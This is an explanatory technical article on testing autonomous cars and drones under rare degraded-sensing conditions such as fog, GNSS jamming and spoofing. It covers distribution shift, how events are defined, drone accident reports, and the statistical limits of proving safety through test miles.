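# Testing Autonomous Systems on Rare Events of Degraded Sensing

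## How autonomous systems sense, and what distribution shift is

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car or delivery drone, that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements for some or all of a task. Engineers build these machines mostly on data from ordinary conditions, when cameras have a clear view and satellite signals arrive normally. Occasionally a sensor delivers much less information than the task needs, and the machine must still choose what to do. Testing for these moments is hard because there are few recorded examples, and they come from particular places and machines.

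On 25 January 2019 in Zurich, a small four-rotor drone, a Matternet M2, took off from a clinic with blood samples for a laboratory across the lake. Its maker, Matternet, operated the flight for Swiss Post. The drone climbed to about 60 m, reached 19 m/s, crossed the shoreline and at 10:10:05 lost its signal from GPS, the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS). It kept to its programmed route for a few seconds. At 10:10:10 an automatic emergency mechanism stopped the motors and released a parachute, and the drone came down in the lake and sank. Nobody was hurt, and the samples survived. The flight director, in a control room outside the city, saw a warning but could not intervene. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's summary report of April 2019, *Summarischer Bericht SUI-9909*, attributes the loss of signal to a probable short circuit in a connector, which cut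 the power to the GPS receiver.

Nobody jammed this drone, but jamming would have left it in much the same position, with a working receiver and no usable signal. Jamming is no longer unusual. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to climb away from its approach to Kuopio, Finland, because of interference.

### From sensor to movement

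A camera records the light that arrives from each direction. It is the best sensor for recognising what things are, but distance has to be estimated from geometry, and glare, darkness and bad weather all degrade the image. Lidar typically sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo after 400 nanoseconds means a surface is 60 m away, and many such points form a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Fog and rain weaken and scatter the pulses. Radar uses radio waves, in cars typically at 77 to 79 GHz, to measure the range, direction and speed of objects. Darkness has little effect on it and weather only slightly more, but stray reflections can make it detect objects that are not there. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews these strengths and weaknesses in detail.

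A GNSS receiver measures the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Four satellites are enough to solve for three coordinates and the error of the receiver's clock. The timing must be very precise, since an error of a millionth of a second corresponds to 300 m. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so fog and jamming don't affect them. Accelerometers measure acceleration and gyroscopes measure rotation. Because these sensors register only changes in motion, a position calculated from them includes any error in the starting point and all the small errors accumulated since.

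A filter combines the readings into one estimate. The usual choice is a Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It first predicts the present position from the last one and the motion measured in between. It then compares the prediction with a fresh measurement and moves part of the way towards it. In one dimension:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

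Here σₚ and σₘ are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction has an uncertainty of 2 m and the GNSS position 1 m, K is 0.8 and the estimate moves four fifths of the way to the GNSS position. When GNSS drops out, only the prediction step remains. An accelerometer that reads 0.05 m/s² too high then produces a position error of ½ × 0.05 × t², which is about 0.6 m after five seconds and 90 m after a minute. Errors in the measured tilt increase the error further. A machine with decent inertial sensors can therefore get through a short gap in satellite navigation almost unharmed, but not a long one.

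The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* describes this arrangement on a drone of the same type, which by then had a second GNSS receiver. Three inertial units, two pressure sensors for altitude, and magnetic compasses supplied the data. The software ran two filters side by side, using one to steer the drone and keeping the other as a backup. If two filters disagree, a third is needed to identify which one is wrong.

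A further layer of software estimates the surroundings. A detector, now usually a neural network, identifies vehicles, people and free space in the camera, lidar and radar data, and more filters track each object over time. A planner then chooses a path based on all these estimates, and a controller turns the path into steering or motor speeds. On the M2, the plan was a list of waypoints and some emergency rules, one of which released the parachute after more than five seconds without GPS.

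The planner acts on the estimate even when it is wrong. In December 2024, at a test range in Oregon, faulty lidar readings led an Amazon delivery drone's software to register a landing while the aircraft was still 66 m up. The software cut power to all six propellers, and the same thing happened to a second drone four minutes later. Sources disagree on why the lidar failed. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes the failure to rain and a software update that had made the sensors more prone to false readings. But according to Flying Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

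The same loss of sensing can also lead to different movements in different systems. In December 2019 a survey drone in the north of England suffered a GPS-compass error and switched to a mode that required manual control. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that it drifted downwind past a line of trees, out of its pilot's sight, and hit the roof of a house. The Zurich drone followed the opposite rule and opened a parachute. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board criticised that rule in *Safety recommendation no. 590* (2023), noting that the aircraft was still stable when the parachute opened, so a landing under power could not be ruled out. A system's fallback, which is what it does when it can no longer carry on, is a design decision that needs to be tested.

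### Training data, test sets and the operational design domain

Training data are the recorded examples from which a learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, learns its behaviour. Each example usually pairs a sensor input with the right answer. A test set is data or scenarios that developers keep out of training and use only to measure the system. If the training data and test set both come from the same drives on the same sunny roads, a good test score shows only that the system copes with those conditions.

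The limits of a dataset can affect decisions even where no machine learning is involved, as the Zurich operation shows. The Swiss aviation authority set the width of the approved corridor using records of more than 100 flights, each with over 3,000 data points, in which the drones stayed within 10 m of the programmed line. This was a sensible use of the data, but the records contained no example of a drone that had lost its way.

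An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The M2's limits amounted to an ODD. The drone could fly a fixed 5.8 km route in winds of up to 8 m/s, with gusts of up to 12 m/s. The rules excluded flight in visible moisture at 5 °C or below, and the operator counted any visibility under 1,500 m as visible moisture. The authority had planned a one-year permit but granted it only to the end of April, because bathers would gather on the shore in the warm months. On the day of the accident, the drone lost its navigation well inside its ODD. The sun shone, the wind was light and visibility was 4,400 m, and the investigators ruled out weather as the cause. Restricting weather and location limits some causes of degraded sensing but not others, such as a bad connector.

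### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for what the sensors deliver and y for the correct answer, for instance whether there is a pedestrian ahead or where the drone really is. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Distribution shift is a difference between two such distributions, the one behind the data a system was built on and the one it meets in use:

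P_build(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

Weimer (2019), in *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, a set of teaching slides, calls the assumption that the two are the same the most fundamental one in machine learning. Weimer also regards shift in this general form as close to hopeless to deal with. To get anywhere one has to say which part of the distribution has changed, and the joint distribution splits in two ways:

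P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models what students know, uses this split to separate three cases that also apply to sensors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y | x), the right answer for any given input, stays the same. Fog causes covariate shift for a detector trained on clear days. The images lose contrast and distant objects fade, but the detector should still label a faint outline of a person as a person, and the vehicle should still brake.

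Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(y), while the distribution of sensor readings for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a detector might catch 99% of jammed minutes and raise a false alarm in 1% of clean minutes. In a region where one minute of flight in 100 is jammed, half of its alarms are real. In a region where one minute in 10,000 is jammed, only about 1% are. Although the detector and the signals are the same, an operator would be right to trust the detector in the first region and might well switch it off in the second.

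In concept shift, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, so the same input calls for a different answer. A camera image of a dark, shiny road shows water in July, but an identical image in January may show ice, which requires a lower speed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this kind of shift can arise where the classes depend on a frame of reference. Spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals, can have a similar effect, since coordinates that matched the drone's position on every earlier flight no longer do.

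A toy example from Weimer shows why the distinction matters. A monitor is trained to flag abnormal accelerometer readings from six cases, in which 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are normal and 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 are abnormal. It learns to flag readings above 1. If abnormal readings later appear at 2.4 to 2.6, the inputs have shifted, but the monitor still flags them all. If they appear at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, it misses two of the three. If readings around 2 become normal, as they might after a change of motor, it is wrong about all of them. The first shift is harmless, so detecting a shift is not the same as detecting a failure. Detecting the last shift requires someone to supply the correct labels, because readings around 2 were already in the training data and checking the readings alone would not reveal the change.

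Real conditions seldom fit a single category. In thick fog, a grey image could show either a pedestrian or an empty road. The best guess then depends on how often people walk there, which varies from place to place. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift in which one follows the other.

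### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A system's own actions can also cause distribution shift. In an open-loop test, engineers replay recorded data and score the system's outputs, which don't affect what it senses next. In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or a real vehicle, the system's actions change what it senses next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes the tests by the distribution of situations in which they score a system, which comes from an expert's driving in an open-loop test and from the system's own driving in a closed-loop test. A car that steers slightly wrong ends up in a position that no expert's recording contains, and may do worse from there.

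Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for driving systems that had been through both. Among seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded human path did not reliably predict how well they drove in simulation. The system with the smallest path error, UniAD, had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which also checks for collisions and progress along the route, was a much better predictor. Across eight systems, its ranking correlated with the closed-loop ranking at 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It still misplaced some systems, such as SafeDrive, a very cautious system that came third in the open-loop ranking and fifth in the closed-loop one, where driving too slowly loses points. The 0.90 figure is weak evidence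 because it comes from only eight systems and one simulator, but the finding that path error alone is a poor predictor agrees with earlier work that the paper cites.

The gap matters a good deal for degraded sensing. If engineers replay the log of a normal flight with the GPS data deleted, they learn how fast the position estimate goes wrong, but not where the drone would have flown using that estimate, because the log contains only the route it actually flew. After the Zurich accident, Matternet fitted its drones with two receivers and ran test flights in which it cut the power to one of them. These closed-loop tests showed that a drone could continue on the remaining receiver, but they did not cover the loss of both, which jamming would cause.

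### What an average score hides

An overall success rate is the average of the success rates in each condition, weighted by each condition's share of the data. Suppose a system succeeds in every ordinary case and fails in every case of dense fog, and that dense fog makes up 0.5% of the test set. Its score is 0.995 × 100% + 0.005 × 0%, or 99.5%. A system that fails at random in one case out of 200 works about as well in dense fog as elsewhere, but it gets the same score, so the overall rate can't be used to tell the two systems apart.

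A system's overall success rate also depends on how often each condition appears in the test set. If the first system moved to a valley where fog fills 20% of its working hours, its success rate would fall to 80% with no change to its software. Even if a condition stays rare, a large fleet will meet it often. Amazon says its drones deliver nearly 6,000 packages a day, according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. A condition present on 0.5% of those deliveries would come up about 30 times a day.

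Rare conditions therefore need their own test cases and scores. Engineers have to work out how to build a test from rare events, which other places, seasons and machines its result applies to, and whether the system fails safely when sensing degrades.

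## What counts as a degraded-sensing event

Testers need a rule for when an event begins and ends so they can count rare events or score a system on them. A degraded-sensing event is a bounded interval in which one or more sensors deliver less information, or less accurate information, than the task needs. A report of fog or a broken camera is therefore not enough on its own to establish that an event occurred.

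Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 22.2 + 22.2² / (2 × 5) metres, or about 72 m, so its cameras must show obstacles at least that far ahead. If fog makes everything beyond 50 m unrecognisable in the image, the cameras fall 22 m short of that distance, and this counts as a degraded-sensing event. At 30 km/h the same car stops in about 15 m, so the same fog does not cause an event.

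A usable record of an event includes its onset and end, the affected sensors, the cause, the severity and the information the task needed. Severity is a physical measure of the degradation, such as visibility in metres, and is separate from the shortfall. In the example, the severity is the same at both speeds, but a shortfall occurs only at 80 km/h.

If the car slows from 80 to 60 km/h, its stopping distance drops to about 44 m and the event ends, even though the fog is as thick as before. Two cars on the same road can therefore log different numbers of events, and a cautious one may log none. The count is a reasonable measure of how often a car was at risk, but it is useless for measuring how often the road is foggy. Engineers who want to know both have to record visibility continuously.

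The need also has to be defined as what the task uses from each sensor before the rest of the system compensates. The Zurich drone's event began when it lost GPS, even though its inertial sensors could probably have compensated for the first few seconds. If an event began only once the combined estimate had gone wrong, the events a system coped with would go unrecorded, and its test set would contain only failures.

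The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines an event more narrowly, as an occurrence at a point in time, such as a traffic light turning green. By this definition, a jammer switching on is an event, but the ten minutes of jamming that follow are not. Anyone who merges records from different teams should check which meaning each team used.

Even with a clear definition, finding the onset in real data is hard. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) provides logs of 1,396 drone flights with naturally occurring errors in the estimated position, orientation or speed. Its labels mark stretches of interest and aren't meant to give exact start and end times, so they can be used to count bad stretches but not to tell whether an alarm came half a second or five seconds after the error began.

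### Faults, strange objects and adversarial images

A component fault is different from a degraded-sensing event, though it can cause one. Possenti and colleagues use the ISO definitions, in which a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. A dead pixel in a camera is a fault, but it rarely hides anything the car needs to detect. Sensing can also degrade without a fault, as when fog hides a pedestrian from a car whose components all work.

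An unfamiliar object in clear view is a different problem from degraded sensing. A lorry lying on its side in bright sunshine may defeat a detector that learned only from upright lorries, but the camera has captured everything needed, and a person looking at the same image would brake. A practical test is to give the sensor data to a competent person, or to the best software available, and see whether either can do the task from it. If so, the weakness lies in the interpretation. The test is imperfect, since few people can read raw radar data and better software may find detail that today's software misses. But it does separate the lorry from a pedestrian in thick fog, where the information needed never reached the camera.

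An optimised adversarial input, which is a pattern computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer, does not count as a degraded-sensing event. If the pattern is a set of stickers on a stop sign, the camera records the stickers accurately, a person still sees a stop sign, and another network may well see one too. Fog, by contrast, removes information for every network. Dazzling the camera with a laser does cause a degraded-sensing event, even though it is a deliberate attack, because it also destroys information.

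It is hard to tell from the system's outputs which of these has happened. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, points out that a drop in a classifier's confidence can come from sensor noise, an unfamiliar input, malicious software or an overheating processor, among other causes. These problems also need different remedies. Switching to another sensor may help with noise but won't fix an overheating processor. A log of low-confidence moments can therefore include problems unrelated to sensing, so identifying degraded-sensing events requires measuring the sensing itself.

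### Five causes and two standards

Possenti and colleagues propose a taxonomy that sorts sensor faults in road vehicles by origin. They use "fault" broadly enough to include bad weather. Their five categories map roughly onto two ISO standards.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A part of the sensor wears out or breaks | An ageing laser diode shortens a lidar's range | ISO 26262 |
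| Environmental | Something outside the sensor blocks, weakens or distorts the signal | Fog, low sun, or mud on the sensor window | ISO 21448 |
| Calibration | The assumed position, angle or focus no longer matches the real one | Vibration tilts a camera | ISO 26262, in most cases |
| Software | The sensor's own software corrupts or delays the data | Frames arrive late or in the wrong order | ISO 26262 |
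| Synergistic | Different causes interact | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which then condenses | Both |

The software category covers only faults in the sensor's own software. A downstream detector that misreads a good image is outside the taxonomy, which fits the distinction between missing information and poor interpretation. The category depends on the root cause and how it acts. For example, heat that bends a radar's packaging is a hardware cause, while heat that makes the sensor's calibration drift is a calibration cause.

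Calibration problems are easy to miss because each sensor still appears healthy. A camera that has turned one degree to the side still gives a sharp picture, but an object 70 m away appears about 1.2 m from its true position, roughly a third of the width of a lane. Giving the camera less weight does not remove the offset, so a person or a monitoring program has to notice that the camera's measurements differ from the lidar's.

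The taxonomy covers only cameras, lidar and radar, but its categories extend easily to satellite navigation. The probable short circuit in Zurich, for example, was a hardware cause. Jamming, or radio interference that drowns out a wanted signal, would belong with the environmental causes, where Possenti and colleagues already put interference between different cars' lidars. The categories don't separate deliberate causes from accidental ones, though, and that distinction matters when a safety team decides which standard applies.

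ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions of the electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles. It assumes that a system working as designed is safe, which is a weak assumption for a car that depends on cameras, because a camera that works perfectly still can't see through fog. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or a working component doesn't perform well enough.

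ISO 21448 describes how such a hazard arises. A triggering condition, such as fog, exposes an insufficiency, such as a camera that shows nothing beyond 50 m. The camera then misses a pedestrian at 65 m. If no other sensor detects the pedestrian, the car keeps going at 80 km/h, which is hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if the pedestrian is in the road and nobody intervenes in time. The insufficiency can also be in the specification, for instance if it doesn't define what the car should do when visibility drops below 70 m.

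Deliberate interference is hard to place in this division. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. But ISO lists electromagnetic interference from the surroundings under several standards, including ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. A faulty roadside transmitter and a jammer in a passing van can have the same effect on a receiver, yet different teams may handle them under different standards. Whether plain jamming exploits a vulnerability is debatable, so each team might leave it to the other.

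The boundary may also change, since ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision and the comment period on its working draft of a new ISO 26262 vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026. Both standards apply only to road vehicles, so a drone maker can use the distinction but can't claim compliance with either.

### How fog removes contrast

Fog droplets scatter light away from the straight path between an object and the camera, and they scatter daylight into that path. The share of the object's light that survives a distance d is

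t = exp(−βd)

where β, the extinction coefficient, describes how thick the fog is. The brightness that the camera records is then

I = J t + A (1 − t)

Here J is the brightness the object would have in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog. As d grows, t approaches zero and every object's brightness approaches that of the fog. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A) t, so the difference in brightness between object and fog shrinks in proportion to t.

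With β = 0.06 per metre, 55% of the original contrast survives at 10 m, 22% at 25 m, 5% at 50 m and about 0.25% (exp(−6)) at 100 m. A common image format stores brightness in 256 steps, and 0.25% of that scale is about 0.6 of a step. At 100 m, a black car in front of white fog would therefore differ from its background by less than one step, and software can't recover that difference by stretching the contrast of a single image.

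Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, visibility is about 3.0/β, which is 50 m in this fog. Possenti and colleagues use 2%, which gives 3.912/β, or 65 m, for the same fog. A car that needs to see 60 m ahead would therefore be in a degraded-sensing event under the 5% threshold but not under the 2% threshold. Test records should give β or state the threshold beside the visibility.

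The formula assumes uniform fog and daylight. Real fog is patchy, and at night a car's headlights brighten the fog nearest to it, so A is no longer constant. The calculation still helps explain why visibility drops so quickly, because each additional 50 m in this fog divides the contrast by 20.

Lidar light travels out and back, so the surviving share is exp(−2βd). For a return from 50 m this is 0.25%, the same as for the camera's view at 100 m. A lidar can detect very faint echoes, so it is not necessarily blind at 50 m. Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection toolkit discards lidar returns from beyond the visibility distance, but they describe this as a simple way to set severity, not as a model of how far a lidar can see.

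The four severity levels (mild, moderate, severe and extreme) are useful for checking whether a system gets worse as conditions do, but nobody has calibrated them against measurements of degraded sensors, and they don't compare well across sensors. For late data, "extreme" means a delay of 0.8 seconds for a camera and 2 seconds for a radar, because both are eight frames behind and the radar produces fewer frames per second. At 80 km/h the car travels 18 m during the camera's delay and 44 m during the radar's, a difference that a severity scale in seconds would show.

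### How jamming weakens a satellite signal

GNSS signals are weaker than the receiver's background noise when they reach the ground. The receiver finds them by comparing the incoming mixture with a copy of the code that each satellite transmits and adding up the matches over time. Engineers measure signal quality by the carrier-to-noise density ratio, C/N₀, which is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise in one hertz of bandwidth. The ratio is expressed in dB-Hz, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A healthy signal of 45 dB-Hz has about 31,600 times the power of the noise in one hertz.

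Interference has much the same effect as extra noise. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, use recordings from an authorised outdoor trial and calculate the effective ratio as

(C/N₀)_eff = g / (1/(C/N₀) + Rκ)

In this formula, g is the share of the satellite signal's power that passes through the receiver's filter, R is the ratio of the jammer's power to the satellite signal's power at the receiver, and κ is the overlap between their frequency spectra after filtering. Two jammers of equal power can have quite different effects because their spectra overlap the signal's by different amounts. Severity therefore has to be measured at the receiver, since a transmitter's power alone is a poor predictor of what the receiver loses.

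If a jammer is 40 dB stronger than a 45 dB-Hz signal, R is 10,000. If the jammer also spreads its power evenly over 20 MHz, and the whole satellite signal lies inside that band and passes the filter, g is about 1 and κ is 1/20,000,000. The denominator is then 1/31,600 + 10,000/20,000,000, or about 0.00053, and its inverse is about 1,880, or 32.7 dB-Hz. The effective ratio falls only by a factor of about 17, or 12.3 dB, because most of the jammer's power does not correlate with the receiver's copy of the code.

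The effect on a receiver depends on what it is doing at the time. The civil GPS code repeats every millisecond. If a receiver adds up a 45 dB-Hz signal over one repetition, the result is about 32 times as strong as the noise. At 32.7 dB-Hz it is only 1.9 times as strong, and the receiver would have to add up the signal for about 17 ms to regain its former margin. This is harder to do on a drone that is turning sharply, because its motion changes the signal during those 17 ms.

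A receiver already tracking its satellites would probably keep tracking most of them at 32.7 dB-Hz, with roughly four times the random error in its distance measurements. A receiver that has just been switched on has to search for each satellite, and may take much longer to find them or miss the weaker ones. Heublein and colleagues note that the effective ratio governs searching, tracking and the decoding of satellite data. They also cite earlier work showing that κ does not capture every way interference distorts tracking. The formula does not give the ratio at which a receiver fails, because that depends on the receiver's design.

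The effective ratio falls less gradually than an operator might expect. With a jammer 20 dB stronger than the signal, it is still 44.4 dB-Hz, and hardly anyone would notice the change. At 50 dB stronger, it is 23.0 dB-Hz. A figure in decibels measures severity, but it doesn't establish that there is an event, because that also depends on the task. A fourfold increase in random error could ruin a precise landing but make no difference to an aircraft that only has to stay within 100 m of its route.

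### Hard cases

In jamming, the receiver loses the signal, whereas in spoofing it accepts a false one. Heublein and colleagues also distinguish meaconing, in which someone rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals. A receiver locked on to a false signal measures that signal's strength, so its C/N₀ may look normal while its position is wrong by a kilometre. This is still a degraded-sensing event, because the position is less accurate than the task needs, but its severity has to be measured in metres of position error or seconds of clock error.

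The effective ratio is a poor substitute. In one of the spoofing trials that Heublein and colleagues analysed, it changed abruptly because the false signal's waveform had changed, although the power stayed at a similar level. The calculation indicates how far the false signal masks the genuine ones, but not whether a receiver has accepted the false signal. Checking that requires an independent reference, such as a surveyed point or another sensor. A camera that freezes and repeats its last good frame presents the same difficulty, because the image is sharp but out of date. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that faulty inputs can each look normal while disagreeing with the true state of the aircraft.

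The attack and the event may start at different times. If a false position moves away from the true one at half a metre per second, and the task can tolerate an error of 10 m, the event begins 20 seconds after the two positions start to diverge. Test records should include both times. Otherwise, an alarm raised after 12 seconds would be scored as false, even though it gave eight seconds' warning of the event.

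Fog that thickens slowly has no natural starting point. Suppose visibility falls steadily from 400 m to 40 m over an hour, and a car needs at least 72 m. The event begins after about 55 minutes, when visibility drops below 72 m. Kabaoglu and Sariel distinguish position errors that appear as a sudden jump, as rapid jitter or as slow drift, and a jump is the easiest to date. In real fog, visibility also wavers, so a single bank of fog could cross the 72 m line a dozen times and be recorded as a dozen events. Engineers can avoid this by using different thresholds for the start and end of an event. For example, an event might start when visibility drops below 72 m and end only once it has stayed above 90 m for a minute. Those numbers are a matter of judgement, but engineers should fix them before looking at the results, because the event count depends on them.

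A sensor may also fail when nothing depends on it. If a car's reversing camera stops working on a motorway, the car has a fault, but a degraded-sensing event begins only if the car selects reverse while the camera is still not working. PX4, the open-source autopilot in Kabaoglu and Sariel's aircraft, can stop using the downward distance sensor above a set height, so a sensor that fails above that height causes no event until the drone descends and needs it. Losing one of two GNSS receivers is likewise a fault but not an event if the other supplies everything the flight needs. But if the safety design requires two working receivers so that they can check each other, losing one is an event immediately.

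A storm that degrades several sensors at once is best counted as one event, with an onset, end and severity recorded for each sensor. Counting a separate event for each sensor would treat one storm as several independent pieces of evidence about the system. For example, if rain reduces the camera's performance below the required level from 14:03 to 14:20 and the lidar's from 14:05 to 14:15, the event lasts 17 minutes, and the ten minutes in which both fall short should be scored separately.

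The overlap matters for design as well as for counting. Suppose a camera and a lidar are each degraded in 1% of driving hours. Both are degraded together in one hour out of 10,000 if the causes are independent, but in one hour out of 100 if the same storms are responsible every time. Possenti and colleagues warn that software, calibration and synergistic causes can undermine the assumption that sensors degrade independently. They regard the assumption as fairly safe for isolated environmental conditions such as low sun, which blinds a camera but not a radar. But their taxonomy lists rain, snow and airborne dust as affecting cameras, lidar and radar, so bad weather can undermine the assumption too.

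## What a small number of rare events can show

The harm that degraded sensing causes depends on how often events occur and how often they end badly. If engineers sort events into classes, such as jamming, dense fog and low sun, the expected number of harmful outcomes per operating hour is

H = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + λ₃p₃ + …

where λₖ is the number of class k events per hour and pₖ is the probability that such an event leads to harm. Each event must belong to only one class, so a storm that degrades the camera and lidar together needs a class of its own. Harm in ordinary conditions adds a further term.

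Engineers can estimate how often events occur from operating logs, weather records and interference monitoring. To estimate the probability that an event leads to harm, they have to put the system through events, but they can use an enriched test set, in which rare events are far more common than in service.

If a drone meets jamming once in 10,000 flying hours, an operator who waits for 60 cases needs about 600,000 hours. A team that can stage a case in ten minutes needs ten hours, because it skips the flying time without jamming. The 60 cases give the same information about p either way, as long as the staged ones resemble the real ones.

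### The rule of three

Suppose the drone comes through n independent tests without harm, and each test had the same probability p of causing it. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. Sixty clean tests bound p at 3/60, or 5%. Multiplying by the event rate of 1 per 10,000 hours bounds jamming's contribution to H at 5 harmful outcomes per million hours.

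Passing all 60 tests puts an upper bound on a drone's failure rate but doesn't show how far below that bound the rate is. A drone that comes to harm in 1% of jamming events would still pass all 60 tests 55% of the time, while a perfect drone would always pass them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves more generally that 1/p tests are too few to distinguish reliably between a system that fails with probability p and one that never fails. The first system has about a 37% chance of passing that many tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 95 tests in total to bring it back to 5%.

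Stronger claims require many more events. To bound jamming's contribution at 1 per 100 million hours, the team must show that p is at most 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 independent events without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of testing, which is feasible for a large programme. Finding 30,000 jamming events that differ from one another is much harder. Running one recording 30,000 times through the same deterministic software counts as a single test.

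A team that bounds ten classes of event separately has ten chances to get a bound wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds at once, it can set each at 99.5% confidence, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 5.3.

Some developers already estimate risk scenario by scenario. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, describes a probabilistic risk assessment that combines Bayesian statistics with reliability analysis. The company uses it to calculate expected collision rates for scenarios that road testing alone would often miss.

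### Proving safety by driving

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated what test driving alone could establish. The American road fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer's cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death before the developer could claim with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

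That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths occur. The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for this question and two harder ones, with the human benchmark per 100 million miles in brackets.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
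| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone and would also need methods such as simulation and scenario tests.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which would reduce the required driving to about a million miles. Bishop reasoned that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. But this works only if driverless cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers'. Degraded sensing could easily make them deadlier, since a car that never detects a pedestrian in fog doesn't brake before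 the impact.

Others objected to the size of the fleet. In a 2025 exchange on the same list, reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Kalra had already noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could do in six weeks what would take 100 cars over 12 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, replied to Jones that RAND had asked what a developer can show before mass operation begins. Strigini seems right, since the evidence is supposed to inform the decision to put 100,000 cars on the road.

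By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost RAND's smallest distance for deaths. At the 2013 rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, so even a record with none would barely support the claim. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Serious injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while average human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% reduction takes far fewer miles to establish than the 20% reduction in RAND's example.

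An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American car insurers, covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The calculation is hard to repeat for Waymo's competitors because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains.

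The results for individual cities are much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.22 per million. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million, which is above the benchmark. A fleet that crashed at the benchmark rate would have had a 15% chance of the same record. In Austin, no serious crashes in 21.1 million miles gives a bound of 0.14, just under the benchmark of 0.17. Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction for both cities.

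These figures don't separate degraded sensing from other driving conditions. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. At an average of 25 mph, though, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours, and a condition that arises once in 10,000 hours would have come up about 1,100 times. A log of how those events ended would be better evidence about p than 60 staged tests.

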